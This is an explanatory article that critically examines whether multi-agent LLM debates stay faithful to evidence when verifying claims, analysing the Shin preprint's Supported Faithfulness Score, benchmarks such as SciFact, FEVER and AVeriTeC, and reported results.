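# Are AI Debates Faithful to the Evidence When They Check Facts?

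## What does it mean to check a claim by debate, and when is the verdict faithful?

Claim verification means deciding whether evidence supports a statement, refutes it or leaves it undecided. Fact-checkers at news organisations do this by hand, and computer scientists have been trying to automate it for more than a decade. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can read a claim with some passages of evidence and return a verdict with a written justification. Several models can also debate the claim first. In some debates, one model argues for the claim and another argues against it. In others, copies of a model compare answers until they agree, or they vote.

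He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Debating Truth*, built a debating fact-checker in the hope that one model would catch what another overlooks. Their motivating case was a leading single-model system that rejected a correct figure for Nigeria's urban population because it relied on a number from 2008 and ignored a newer one it had also retrieved. However, Shin (2026), in the single-author preprint *The Reasoning Trap*, concludes that debate tends to leave verdicts about as accurate while the reasoning behind them becomes less faithful to the evidence.

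### One claim, three procedures

SciFact is a collection of scientific claims paired with abstracts of research papers. One claim is that rapamycin, a drug that suppresses the immune system, slows ageing in fruit flies. The relevant words in the abstract are "feeding rapamycin to adult Drosophila produces life span extension". *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced SciFact, gives "supports" as the right label. The step from abstract to label is small, but a reader has to know that *Drosophila* is a fruit fly and accept a longer life as a sign of slower ageing. The paper's baseline system got this claim wrong.

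A single model receives one prompt with the claim, the abstract and an instruction to choose a label and explain the choice, and nobody challenges its answer. For example, it might write that flies lived longer on the drug, that this indicates slower ageing, and that the abstract therefore supports the claim.

DebateCV, a system built by He and colleagues, is a convenient template for a two-sided debate. Two debaters receive the claim and the same evidence. One must defend the claim and the other must attack it, regardless of what either would have answered if asked directly. On rapamycin, the affirmative side would open with the feeding result. The negative side might reply that living longer is different from ageing more slowly, since a drug could prevent one common cause of death without affecting ageing. After each round, a third model, which He and colleagues call the moderator and others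 call the judge, summarises the arguments and decides whether to continue. It stops the debate once the arguments and the points in dispute no longer change, then writes a verdict and a justification. A judge that found the negative side persuasive would return "not enough information". That verdict would be wrong by SciFact's labels, even though the objection is reasonable.

A consensus debate assigns no sides. Three copies of a model might each read the claim and the abstract and answer separately. Suppose two answer "supported" and the third answers "not enough information" because of the gap between lifespan and ageing. Each copy then reads the other two answers and is told to treat them as advice and give an updated answer. The third copy may change its answer, or it may persuade the others. The copies usually agree after a few rounds, and a vote can decide if they don't. Researchers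 often compare debate with a baseline of voting without discussion, in which several copies each answer once and the most common label wins.

These procedures produce different texts. The single model writes one justification, the two-sided debate produces a transcript of deliberately partisan argument followed by the judge's own account, and a vote may produce only a tally. Any measurement of how well "the reasoning" follows the evidence therefore depends on which text the researcher scores.

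### Where the two kinds of debate come from

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose answers are too complicated to judge directly. In the proposed game, two agents each state an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements. A human picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the agents learn by playing against themselves. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting.

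Their case for optimism is that a debate only has to follow one line of argument. If one agent recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali, the first can object that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second can point to an expedited passport service, without the judge surveying every fact about both places. Complexity theory supplies an idealised version of the argument. A judge limited to polynomial time can check any answer that comes with a short proof, which covers the problems in NP. Given two optimal debaters and polynomially many turns, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe to be much larger. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, later noted that the original framework is limited by its assumption that the honest debater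 can simulate a deterministic AI system for exponentially many steps. They designed protocols in which polynomially many steps are enough.

All of this applies to optimal players, whereas the debaters in DebateCV are ordinary chat models that follow a prompt and have not been trained to win. Irving and colleagues also set a condition that matters for fact-checking. Debaters may reveal small parts of material that is too large for the judge to read, but this works only if they cannot lie about what those parts contain. In their one experiment, debaters revealed pixels from images of handwritten digits to a classifier acting as judge, and debate raised its accuracy with six pixels from 59.4% to 88.9%.

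Consensus debate originated separately, in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), as a way to get better answers, with no human judge. The experiments mostly used three copies of ChatGPT debating for two rounds. On 100 arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 67.0% for one copy to 81.8% after debate. On 100 grade-school mathematics problems, it rose from 77.0% to 85.0%, but a majority vote without debate reached 81.0%. Each figure has a reported uncertainty of nearly four points, so the extra gain from debating is doubtful. Accuracy also improved on factual tasks, such as writing biographies of computer scientists. Du and colleagues scored the biographies against facts from Wikipedia that were not in the prompt. The scores therefore measure whether the statements were true, not whether they were faithful to a source,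 because the models were given none.

Findings about one kind of debate may not hold for the other. A two-sided debate guarantees that someone contests the claim, but when the claim is plainly true or plainly false, one debater must argue for a wrong conclusion. The outcome then depends on the judge, who may be swayed by the better advocate or default to a neutral verdict. In a consensus debate, disagreement can disappear after a single exchange. Du and colleagues found their model copies relatively "agreeable", and some groups settled on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it. In other cases, every copy began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one.

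Even two-sided debates can give different results depending on how they are set up. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes two earlier experiments on the same reading-comprehension questions, of which only the later one found that debate helped judges. The researchers behind that experiment attribute the difference partly to longer debates and to their judges being unable to read the story at all. Shin tests both kinds of debate and calls both "multi-agent debate". One of Shin's conditions is called DebateCV, but the preprint describes it as a "conformity-vote" variant, and the moderated debates of He and colleagues do not end in such a vote.

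### Four things a good verdict might have

People who call an automated fact-checker reliable may mean that its verdicts are correct, that its statements are true, that its reasoning follows from the evidence, or that the reasoning it prints is the reasoning it used. The rapamycin claim can illustrate how these four meanings differ.

A verdict is correct if it matches the annotators' label. "Supported" is correct for the rapamycin claim, and would be even if the model had picked it at random. The label describes what the evidence shows, which may differ from what is true. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian" in *FEVER*, a benchmark built on Wikipedia. A sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer seems to refute the claim, but they advised annotators to choose "not enough info" because a person can hold two citizenships and annotators should not use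 their own knowledge of the world to choose a label.

A statement is factual if it is true of the world, whatever evidence the model received. For example, a model might write that rapamycin inhibits a protein called mTOR. This is true, and a reader who checked a textbook would accept it. But if the abstract the model received never mentions mTOR, the evidence doesn't support the statement.

Reasoning is faithful to the evidence when the evidence supports it. Here, the abstract supports the statement "Flies fed rapamycin lived longer," so the statement is faithful. Faithful reasoning can still reach a false conclusion. If someone changed the abstract to report shorter lives, faithful reasoning would lead a model to the false conclusion that the drug shortened the flies' lives. Shin's Supported Faithfulness Score measures faithfulness from 0 to 1 by averaging how well the evidence supports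 each assertion in a text.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, instead call an explanation faithful when it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. They contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A model's paragraph about the feeding experiment could be faithful to the evidence, with support in the abstract for every assertion, but unfaithful in their sense if the verdict really came from a resemblance between the claim and some text in the model's training data.

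Nobody can detect that by reading the paragraph. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who rate explanations are measuring plausibility, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation is faithful would not need the explanation. They also advise against using correct labels in the test, because an explanation of a wrong decision can be faithful too. One method they discuss, erasure, removes the passages that the explanation presents as decisive and checks whether the decision changes. If the feeding sentence is removed and the model still returns "supported", the sentence was not necessary to the verdict. But the model may still have relied on the sentence when it was present, and on memory when it was absent. Jacovi and Goldberg think strict faithfulness is probably unattainable and ask for a graded measure. Shin's score is graded, but it compares text with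 evidence, so a justification written after the verdict can score well.

### Right verdicts from memory

Parametric knowledge is what a model has stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and can state without seeing a source. Because a model can draw on this knowledge, a correct verdict is weak evidence that it reasoned well. A model trained on biomedical papers may already have stored the rapamycin result. If asked to justify its verdict, it might write that the drug lengthens life in mice and that the biology of ageing is similar across many animals. The verdict would be correct and both statements broadly true, but a feeding experiment on flies supports neither statement.

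Shin explains accurate but unfaithful debates as cases where the verdict comes from memory and does not change, while the justification shifts towards what the other participants say. This is an interpretation of the scores. A more direct test would withhold the evidence and see which verdicts stay the same.

He et al. ran such a test on 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a benchmark drawn from published fact-checks. DebateCV, with a moderator trained for the task, scored 83.4% when it had the evidence that human fact-checkers used and 65.0% when it had none. The second score need not reflect much parametric knowledge. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, report that 61.0% of those 500 claims carry the label "refuted", so a program that always answered "refuted" would score 61.0%. The moderator could have learned to favor that answer from its training claims, which had a similar balance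 of labels.

GPT-4o alone, without evidence, scored 34.4% in the same experiment and 53.2% in *ClaimCheck* (2025), which used the same set of claims. Differences in the prompt or the model version could explain a gap this large. Both scores are lower than the score for giving the same answer to every claim. This does not prove that the model knew nothing, because "not enough evidence" is a sensible reply when the model has no evidence, but it is usually scored as wrong.

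For SciFact, Wadden and colleagues trained a classifier on the claims alone, and it chose the right label 44.5% of the time on the development set. Always answering "supports" would have scored about 41%, so the wording of the claims apparently reveals little about the labels. But the classifier was RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model far smaller than current chat models. A larger model might remember more published biology and score higher.

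### The claims and the samples

FEVER, SciFact and AVeriTeC differ most in where their claims come from. For FEVER, Thorne and colleagues had annotators write single-fact claims from sentences in the introductions of popular Wikipedia pages, then alter them, for instance by negating a claim or swapping one entity for another. Annotators who did not know the source sentence then labelled each claim and recorded the sentences that supported or refuted it. About 17% of the claims need more than one sentence of evidence.

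SciFact starts from citation sentences, in which one paper reports the finding of another. Wadden and colleagues had experts and life-science students rewrite these as atomic claims, each about a single finding. A label describes how one abstract bears on one claim. Wadden and colleagues write that determining whether the claim itself is true would require a systematic review by a team of experts. Papers usually describe the work they cite correctly, so refuted claims were rare, and an expert created some by writing negations. Wadden and colleagues call their claims natural, while Schlichtkrull and colleagues class SciFact as synthetic alongside FEVER, and each description fits part of the collection.

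Schlichtkrull and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built the AVeriTeC dataset from claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Annotators reconstructed each check as a series of questions and answered them from the web, using pages older than the claim as far as possible. AVeriTeC has an extra label for cases where sources conflict or a technically true claim misleads by leaving out context.

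| Benchmark | Evidence | Labels | Full size | Claims in a debate experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Introductions of Wikipedia pages | Supported, refuted, not enough info | 185,445 | Shin: 1,000 |
| SciFact | 5,183 research abstracts | Supports, refutes, no info | 1,409 | Shin: 300 |
| AVeriTeC | Question-and-answer pairs from web pages | Supported, refuted, not enough evidence, conflicting evidence or cherry-picking | 4,568 | He and colleagues: 500 |

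The debate experiments used about 0.5% of FEVER, 21% of SciFact and 11% of AVeriTeC. For SciFact, Shin specifies "the standard 300-claim evaluation split", which could be either the development set or the test set. The difference affects how to interpret a score, because always answering "supports" scores 41% on the development set and 33% on the test set, where the three labels are equally common.

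Sample size also limits how small a difference an experiment can detect. An accuracy near 60% has a 95% margin of error of roughly 5.5 points on 300 claims, 4.3 points on 500 and 3 points on 1,000. Those margins cover only random sampling error within one benchmark, not the effect of moving from biomedical abstracts to Wikipedia, which changes both the evidence and how much a model is likely to know beforehand.

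## How is faithfulness to evidence scored?

The main result of *The Reasoning Trap* is a fall in Shin's Supported Faithfulness Score (SFS). Poor reasoning lowers this score, but so do some harmless changes, such as rewording a finding. A better-known measure, FActScore, ranks two of Shin's protocols in the opposite order.

### From a paragraph to a number

First, a language model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) reads a piece of reasoning and lists its atomic claims. Each claim should have one subject and one predicate, and a reader should be able to check it without the others. A compound such as "X because Y" becomes two claims, X and Y. Remarks about the style or method of the reasoning are excluded, since no passage of evidence could confirm them.

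Two smaller models then compare each claim with each passage. A sentence encoder called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 turns both texts into vectors and measures the angle between them. The result, cosine similarity, is close to 1 when the texts are alike in wording and meaning and close to 0 when they have little in common. The other model, DeBERTa-v3-large, estimates how likely it is that the passage entails the claim. Shin records 1 if the estimate reaches a threshold, normally 0.7, and 0 if it does not. A claim's score is its best result against any single passage:

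*s*ᵢ = max over passages of (similarity × entailment)

SFS is the plain average of these scores over all the claims in the text.

Because of the multiplication, a claim needs both entailment and similarity to score well. The sentence "rapamycin shortened the lives of fruit flies" closely resembles the SciFact abstract about rapamycin, but the abstract does not entail it, so it scores 0. Here is how a short justification of the rapamycin verdict might score, with invented similarities:

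| Claim in the justification | Similarity | Does the abstract entail it? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies fed rapamycin lived longer | 0.8 | Yes | 0.8 |
| Rapamycin inhibits a protein called mTOR | 0.7 | No | 0 |
| The flies were adults when they ate the drug | 0.6 | Yes | 0.6 |

The average is 1.4 / 3, or 0.467. Suppose the justification also includes the statement that the experiment used insects. The abstract entails this, since *Drosophila* is an insect, but its wording is so different that the similarity is only 0.3. The average falls to 1.7 / 4, or 0.425, because the new statement, though true and supported, scored below the average of the others.

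One design property listed in Shin's main text is that adding an entailed claim never lowers SFS. Shin corrects this in an appendix, explaining that the property holds for the sum of the claim scores but that the average can fall. Shin writes there that the preprint therefore reports SFS together with the number of claims and other diagnostics. The main results table has columns for accuracy, SFS, confidence and cost, but not for the number of claims.

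The similarity term also makes the scale hard to interpret. Shin's single-prompt baseline scored 0.349 on SciFact, but the evidence could have supported half of its claims at an average similarity of 0.7, or all of them at 0.35. A fall in SFS could therefore mean less support, looser wording or both.

### Faithful text that scores badly

The paraphrase "The drug helped the insects survive to a greater age" reports the same finding as the abstract but shares few words with it, so it would probably get a lower similarity score than a near-quotation. A text that copies the abstract word for word scores close to 1, even if it then reaches the wrong verdict.

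The entailment test can also reject sound statements. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a study of models that search for information while they reason, notes that strict entailment may undercount faithful steps when the link is implicit or the wording is more abstract, so it reports a language model's ratings alongside the entailment scores. In fact-checking, this problem arises when the right label is "not enough information", because good reasoning then consists largely of statements about what the evidence lacks, such as "the abstract does not measure the rate of ageing". No sentence in the abstract entails that, so an entailment model may well score it 0. A conclusion that follows only from two passages together may also score 0, because SFS tests each passage separately.

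Entailment models also sometimes score text as more faithful than it is. *Faithful by Design* (2026) compared entailment scores with human ratings of 51 summaries of clinical trials. The best of three entailment measures had a rank correlation of only 0.304 with the human faithfulness scores, and the correlation was weakest for unsupported claims. For example, a sentence that adds a drug mechanism missing from the trial record may get a high entailment score because nothing in the record contradicts it. The mTOR sentence in the table above adds such a mechanism. It scored 0 in the worked example, but a real entailment model might give it a high score.

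Splitting "X because Y" into X and Y creates a different problem by dropping the claim that Y is a reason for X. Suppose a judge writes that the abstract refutes the rapamycin claim because flies on the drug lived longer. The statement about the flies earns its full score, even though it supports the claim. SFS measures support for separate assertions, not the quality of the argument. *DecMetrics* (2025) proposes using an entailment model to check whether the extracted claims, taken together, still support the original text. This test might expose the loss, since X and Y together do not entail "X because Y".

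If the text is only a verdict, such as "supported", the list of claims may be empty, and the SFS formula then divides zero by zero. Shin treats the result as zero faithfulness. This convention produces the preprint's most striking figure, an SFS of 0.006 for a debate that ends in a majority vote and outputs a verdict about 30 characters long. Shin calls this the elimination of reasoning, which is a fair description of the output. But a one-word verdict contains no unfaithful statements either, so a researcher could just as reasonably record the score as missing.

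DeepEval, another widely used tool, errs in the opposite direction. It counts a text as faithful when its claims do not contradict the supplied passages. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a model that received no passages scored 0.978, higher than every system that received them (0.893 to 0.902). The paper calls this score a measurement artefact, since there were no passages to contradict.

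Two-sided debate complicates scoring because the protocol requires one debater to defend the wrong answer. Suppose each side makes ten claims. The better-supported debater's claims average 0.4, and the opponent's score 0 because the evidence supports none of them. If a researcher pools the two sides, SFS is 0.2, half the better-supported side's score. If the judge ignored every unsupported argument and wrote a sound verdict, this drop would reflect only the instructions to the debaters, yet it would be about as large as the falls of roughly 40% that Shin reports for debate.

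It therefore matters which text Shin scored, but this is unclear from the preprint. The methods section mentions "reasoning text" and the "reasoning trace" after a round, which could mean both debaters' turns, one debater's turns or the closing account. It refers readers to supplementary files for prompts and aggregation rules. For SocraSynth, a two-sided debate in Shin's experiment, the overall SFS is 0.213, but the round-by-round scores for the same model start at 0.156 and are lower in every later round. The overall score cannot be the average of those rounds or the score of the last one. It may come from a closing summary or from a different set of claims.

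### Checks on the calculation

Shin varied parts of the scoring procedure to see whether the protocols kept their order from most to least faithful. Using 200 claims for each of eight protocols, Shin replaced cosine similarity first with simple word overlap and then with entailment alone. The rank correlations between the resulting orders ranged from 0.94 to 1.00, where 1 means an identical order. This is good evidence that paraphrase does not drive the ranking, because a score based on entailment alone does not penalise rewording that passes the entailment check. Changing the entailment threshold to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 kept the order the same and changed the scores by no more than 0.05.

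The check on length is weaker. The main text describes a comparison of terse, standard and verbose outputs, but the appendix instead reports a correlation between reasoning length and SFS, which Shin calculated afterwards across 13,630 FEVER evaluations. The correlation was close to zero (−0.02, or 0.05 by rank), which rules out a simple bonus for long texts. However, the pool mixes all the protocols, including some with very short outputs and scores near zero. Those outputs push the correlation up, so longer texts may have scored lower among the rest. A breakdown by protocol would show whether they did.

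Shin compared the claims that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted from 150 texts. The two models often produced different lists. Their average overlap was 0.49 on a soft version of the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items and gives credit for near matches. The numbers of claims they found in each text correlated at only 0.57. The protocols still ranked in the same order with both models, and Shin concludes that SFS rankings are "decomposer-invariant".

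That conclusion is too broad because the test covered only three protocols: the single prompt, SocraSynth and Evidence-Grounded Socratic Reasoning (EGSR), Shin's question-based alternative to debate. Three protocols can be ranked in only six ways, so two random rankings would match one time in six. On the full set of SciFact claims, the single prompt and EGSR differ by just 0.006. The check mainly supports the finding that SocraSynth scores lower than the other two with either model, but it cannot show that all 16 protocols would keep their ranks.

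*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) gives a reason to be cautious about such scores. It ran several extraction methods on the same biographies and found that FActScore changed with the method, and that a higher score did not necessarily mean better extraction. The paper recommends discarding any extracted claim that the original text does not support, because otherwise the extractor's mistakes lower the writer's score. Shin's description of SFS includes no such filter.

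Shin also tested whether SFS provides information that accuracy does not. Among pairs of texts that had the same verdict but came from different protocols, 70% differed in SFS by more than 0.05, so SFS is clearly not the same as accuracy. But random scores would also pass this test, and it does not show that the higher-scoring text was more faithful.

Finally, Shin uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error. The chance that an average of *N* independent scores between 0 and 1 misses the true mean by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2*N*ε²). With 300 scores, this bound is about 0.5% for an error above 0.10 and about 45% for an error above 0.05. The preprint defines *N* as the number of atomic claims in a text but uses 300, the number of SciFact items. For a single justification with five claims, the bound on an error above 0.10 is greater than 1, so it guarantees nothing. SFS is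 therefore suited to comparing averages over many items and is of little use for judging a single verdict.

### Other measures

The evidence utilisation rate is the fraction of the supplied passages that a text cites. A justification that cites four of eight passages scores 0.5. In Shin's SciFact experiment, the rate was 0.62 for the single prompt and 0.50 for SocraSynth. The definition does not specify what counts as citing a passage, and the rate does not take into account whether the cited passages are relevant. One sentence settles the rapamycin claim, so a justification that cited only that sentence would be faithful but have a low rate. Adding irrelevant passages to the evidence would lower the rate further, even if the reasoning stayed the same.

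RAGAS is a set of measures for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers questions from passages that a search has found. To compute its faithfulness score, a language model splits the response into statements and decides whether a reader could infer each one from the retrieved passages. The score is the share of statements that pass. A loose paraphrase counts as much as a quotation because the score doesn't measure similarity to the passages. *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses this score in a debating fact-checker, where a debate continues if either side scores below 0.7.

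FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, also reports a share of atomic claims, but it checks them against a reference source such as Wikipedia, regardless of what evidence the model received, so it measures factuality. The rapamycin justification scores quite differently on the four measures, with and without the remark about insects. The last row assumes a reference source that confirms every claim.

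| Measure | What each claim earns | Three claims | Four claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFS | Its similarity if the evidence entails it, otherwise 0 | 0.467 | 0.425 |
| RAGAS faithfulness | 1 if it follows from the passages, otherwise 0 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| DeepEval faithfulness | 1 unless the passages contradict it | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| FActScore | 1 if the reference source confirms it, otherwise 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

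The extra claim lowers SFS and raises the RAGAS score, although both are supposed to measure faithfulness to the evidence.

Shin compared SFS with FActScore on the same trials. The two had a correlation of 0.61, so texts that scored well on one tended to score well on the other. But SocraSynth's average FActScore was higher than the single prompt's (0.59 against 0.32), while its average SFS was about 39% lower. Shin writes that FActScore ranks debate above EGSR, but the figures quoted are for SocraSynth and the single prompt, and the preprint gives no FActScore for EGSR.

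It also gives two explanations for the reversal. According to the main text, debate produces statements that are individually true but lack support in the evidence. According to the appendix, the high FActScore is a "fluency confound", which suggests that smooth writing inflated it. If the first explanation is right, debate nearly doubled the share of true statements, which someone who wants accurate background on a medical claim might consider a benefit. Checking a sample of the SocraSynth statements against medical sources would help decide between the explanations.

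Measures of faithfulness often disagree. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compared two measures of faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects how the model decided. On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, the two measures disagreed on whether an explanation was faithful in 48.3% of cases, averaged over four models.

### Eleven raters

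Researchers usually decide which measure to trust by comparing each one with human ratings. *Faithfulness metric fusion* (2025) calls this the gold standard. Shin planned such a comparison and preregistered the prediction that SFS would correlate with human ratings at more than 0.70. Ten people in a Korean-language group each rated 30 FEVER items, and three in an English-language group each rated 200 SciFact items. Two people were in both groups, so eleven took part in total. For each item, they read the evidence and a model's reasoning, rated the reasoning's faithfulness from 1 to 5, and said whether it contained an unsupported claim.

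Raters agreed on the five-point scale little or no more often than chance would predict. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was no higher than 0.018 in either group. In the English group, pairs of raters gave the same rating 22.2% of the time, against 21.7% expected by chance, and all three raters agreed on only 4.5% of the items.

This form of kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as being as far apart as a 1 and a 5, so it can miss rough agreement. On 25.0% of the English items, the highest and lowest ratings were at least three points apart. Independent random ratings would produce a gap that large on a third to a half of the items, depending on how often the raters used the ends of the scale. The raters may therefore have agreed slightly on which texts were better, but their ratings were still too noisy to use for validation.

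Shin also reports that the average ratings of the two people in both groups shifted by 0.8 and 1.4 points, and takes this as evidence that individuals are inconsistent across languages and subjects. But the shifts may be regression to the mean. In the Korean-language group, these two had the lowest and highest averages of all ten raters, 1.97 and 4.68. In English, their averages were 2.77 and 3.28, so both moved towards the middle, as extreme raters usually do when measured again. They also rated different texts the second time, and a careful rater ought to give different scores to texts of different quality. A proper test of consistency would have them rate the same texts twice.

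Shin did not calculate the correlation between SFS and the human ratings because the ratings agreed so little. This was reasonable, since unreliable ratings would have produced a low correlation even if SFS were excellent. Shin takes the disagreement as evidence about people, arguing that ratings of the kind researchers commonly use are unstable and that SFS is a better standard because its rankings are stable. But SFS still has not been validated against human judgement, and stable rankings do not show that it measures faithfulness.

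The other possible reading is that this particular rating task failed. Shin acknowledges that it was unusually demanding, since raters with no specialist training had to break a long chain of reasoning into claims themselves before choosing a number. Results from the yes-or-no question support this reading. For pairs of English-language raters, Cohen's kappa was between 0.146 and 0.583 on that question, compared with between −0.012 and 0.028 on the five-point scale. Agreement was still poor in the Korean-language group, where one rater reported an unsupported claim in every item and another in 5% of them, so those two almost certainly understood the question differently.

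In another test, six language models, all released by early 2025, looked for unfaithful reasoning in 15 of the items. Shin reports that the human group identified none of the 15, while the models identified six on average and the best, Llama 3 70B, identified nine. The correct answers came from Shin's own theory, which predicts that all 15 items are unfaithful, so a program that called everything unfaithful would get a perfect score. The human score of zero is also hard to reconcile with a rater who objected to every FEVER item, and the preprint does not explain how the individual answers were combined. The test may show that models raise more objections than people do, but it cannot show that those objections are correct.

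### Where people do agree

Other recent studies found much better agreement, mostly on easier material. For *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two people experienced in evaluating RAG systems rated 50 answers to questions from three reading and question-answering benchmarks. Their ratings correlated at 0.96 with each other and above 0.77 with RAGAS scores from a language model. *ragR* (2026) presents a version of RAGAS for the R programming language. Its automated faithfulness judgements matched human annotators' judgements in 90.1% to 93.1% of cases across three experiments. Agreement between the annotators was slightly higher.

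These results are evidence that people can rate faithfulness consistently, at least for some tasks. They do not show that people could do so for Shin's texts, because answering a question from a passage is simpler than arguing over a scientific claim. They also do not validate SFS, which uses a different formula from RAGAS and a small entailment model instead of a large language model.

Agreement scores can also be low without much real disagreement, because the ratings barely vary. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), a study of a RAG system in commercial use, three annotators rated 100 responses, and their agreement on faithfulness was 0.01 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa. Nearly all the responses had received top marks, with an average of 4.78 out of 5. The averaged ratings still had a rank correlation of 0.59 with an automated judge's ratings. Lack of variation does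 not explain the low agreement in Shin's English-language group, where chance agreement was 21.7%. With five possible ratings, the minimum is 20%, which occurs when raters use all five equally often, so the group's ratings were well spread and the disagreement was real.

Scoring smaller units of text may help. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a paper on evaluating summaries, argues that human faithfulness annotations are "not locally faithful". It instructs an automated evaluator to pass or fail one sentence at a time. A sentence passes only if the source directly supports every factual claim in it, and doubtful sentences fail.

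Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, warns that it is hard to predict how well a measure will work on a new dataset and recommends testing the available measures on that dataset. For SFS, annotators could read a few hundred of the claims GPT-4o extracted, each beside its best-matching passage, and judge yes or no whether the passage entails the claim. Comparing their answers with DeBERTa's, separately for debates and single prompts, would show whether the entailment model makes more mistakes on one kind of text than the other.

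## What happened when models debated 300 scientific claims?

Shin compared 16 ways of checking the same 300 SciFact claims, with GPT-4o as the main model. A single prompt scored highest on both accuracy and SFS. Every debate scored lower on both, some by much more than others.

The raw outputs are public, and Shin, the preprint's sole author, promises to release the code once a journal or conference accepts the paper. Shin used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a partial replication, but both date from 2024 and have since been replaced several times. The scores may not carry over to current models, which might follow the evidence more closely, or might remember more biomedical research and rely on the evidence less.

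### The 16 conditions

Three of the conditions are baselines, five are debates and four are versions of EGSR, which replaces argument with questions answered from retrieved passages. The other four are rival methods or partial versions of a system. One of these, SocraticNet, appears only in the appendix, and the main text names 15 conditions.

In the original SocraSynth debate, described in *SocraSynth* (2024), one model argues for a position, another argues against it, and each then tries to refute the other. A setting called contentiousness controls how combative they are. The program divides it by 1.2 after each round, so in the last of five rounds, the number Shin used, it would be about 48% of its initial value. Both models then give closing statements. According to *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* (2024), a human moderator typically sets the topic and gathers conciliatory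 final remarks to help people make a decision. Neither paper has the debate end with a choice among three labels, so Shin's version needed an extra step to turn the debate into a verdict.

Shin's "Vanilla MAD" (multi-agent debate) is a consensus debate in which copies of GPT-4o discuss a claim for three rounds and then vote. Shin's DebateCV also involves a vote, unlike the moderated system of the same name. Debate+RAG combines debate with retrieval. Shin calls the remaining debate, UDPO, "unilateral" but does not expand the abbreviation.

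Accuracy in this experiment is the share of verdicts that match the benchmark's labels, which makes the figures hard to compare with earlier results on SciFact. Wadden and colleagues designed the benchmark so that a system also had to find the relevant abstracts and pick out the sentences that justified each label. *SciFact-Open* (2022), which builds on the benchmark, scores systems on how completely and precisely they identify and label the abstracts that contain evidence, so an accuracy of 0.588 has no direct equivalent among its scores.

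Each SciFact label describes how one abstract bears on one claim, so an experimenter who supplies the evidence must choose an abstract to pair with each claim that no abstract settles. An abstract about an unrelated disease would make the right label obvious, while one about the same drug but a different outcome would make it much harder to find. The preprint does not explain how this choice was made, and the choice could affect accuracy in every condition.

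### The scores

The percentages in this table compare each condition with the single prompt.

| Condition | Type | Accuracy | SFS | Accuracy kept | SFS kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | One model | 0.588 | 0.349 | 100% | 100% |
| Socratic chain of thought | One model | 0.541 | 0.221 | 92% | 63% |
| SocraSynth | Two-sided debate | 0.481 | 0.213 | 82% | 61% |
| Debate+RAG | Debate with retrieval | 0.494 | 0.204 | 84% | 58% |
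| DebateCV (Shin's version) | Debate with a "conformity vote" | 0.517 | 0.200 | 88% | 57% |
| Majority-vote debate | Consensus debate | 0.536 | 0.006 | 91% | 2% |
| UDPO | "Unilateral" debate | 0.165 | 0.207 | 28% | 59% |
| EGSR | Questions answered from evidence | 0.482 | 0.343 | 82% | 98% |

The other eight conditions had accuracies between 0.211 and 0.514 and SFS between 0.234 and 0.338, so none beat the single prompt on either measure.

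Shin's headline result is that DebateCV keeps 88% of baseline accuracy while SFS drops by 43%. Both figures are relative to the single prompt. If both are stated as losses, accuracy fell by 12%, from 0.588 to 0.517, and SFS fell by 43%, from 0.349 to 0.200.

This comparison makes the loss of accuracy look small, because even a program that answered "supports" every time would be right on 41% of the claims in SciFact's development set. If Shin used that set, the single prompt scored 17.8 points higher than the program and DebateCV scored 10.7 points higher, so DebateCV kept 60% of the single prompt's advantage. If Shin used the test set, where the program would score 33%, DebateCV kept 72%. The debate therefore lost between 28% and 40% of the advantage, which is much closer to the 43% loss of SFS.

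The sample is also too small to establish how much accuracy DebateCV lost. The 7.1-point difference is about 21 claims. Treating the two conditions as independent samples gives a margin of error of about 8 points, so the true loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to 15 points. Because both conditions checked the same claims, a paired comparison might narrow that range, but Shin does not report one for this difference.

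Shin applies a different standard to accuracy elsewhere in the preprint. A version of EGSR that uses a small language model for part of the work had an accuracy of 0.504, or 86% of the baseline. Shin had predicted that it would at least match the single prompt and records the prediction as failed. DebateCV's accuracy was only 1.3 points higher, or about four claims, yet Shin describes it as preserved.

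Two methods can be equally accurate and still give different verdicts. DebateCV's net loss of 21 correct verdicts could have come from correcting 20 of the single prompt's mistakes and making 41 new ones. If Shin is correct that models retrieve verdicts from memory and that debate changes only the justification, the two methods should mostly get the same claims right. Comparing the public outputs claim by claim could test this.

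### The Debate Trap

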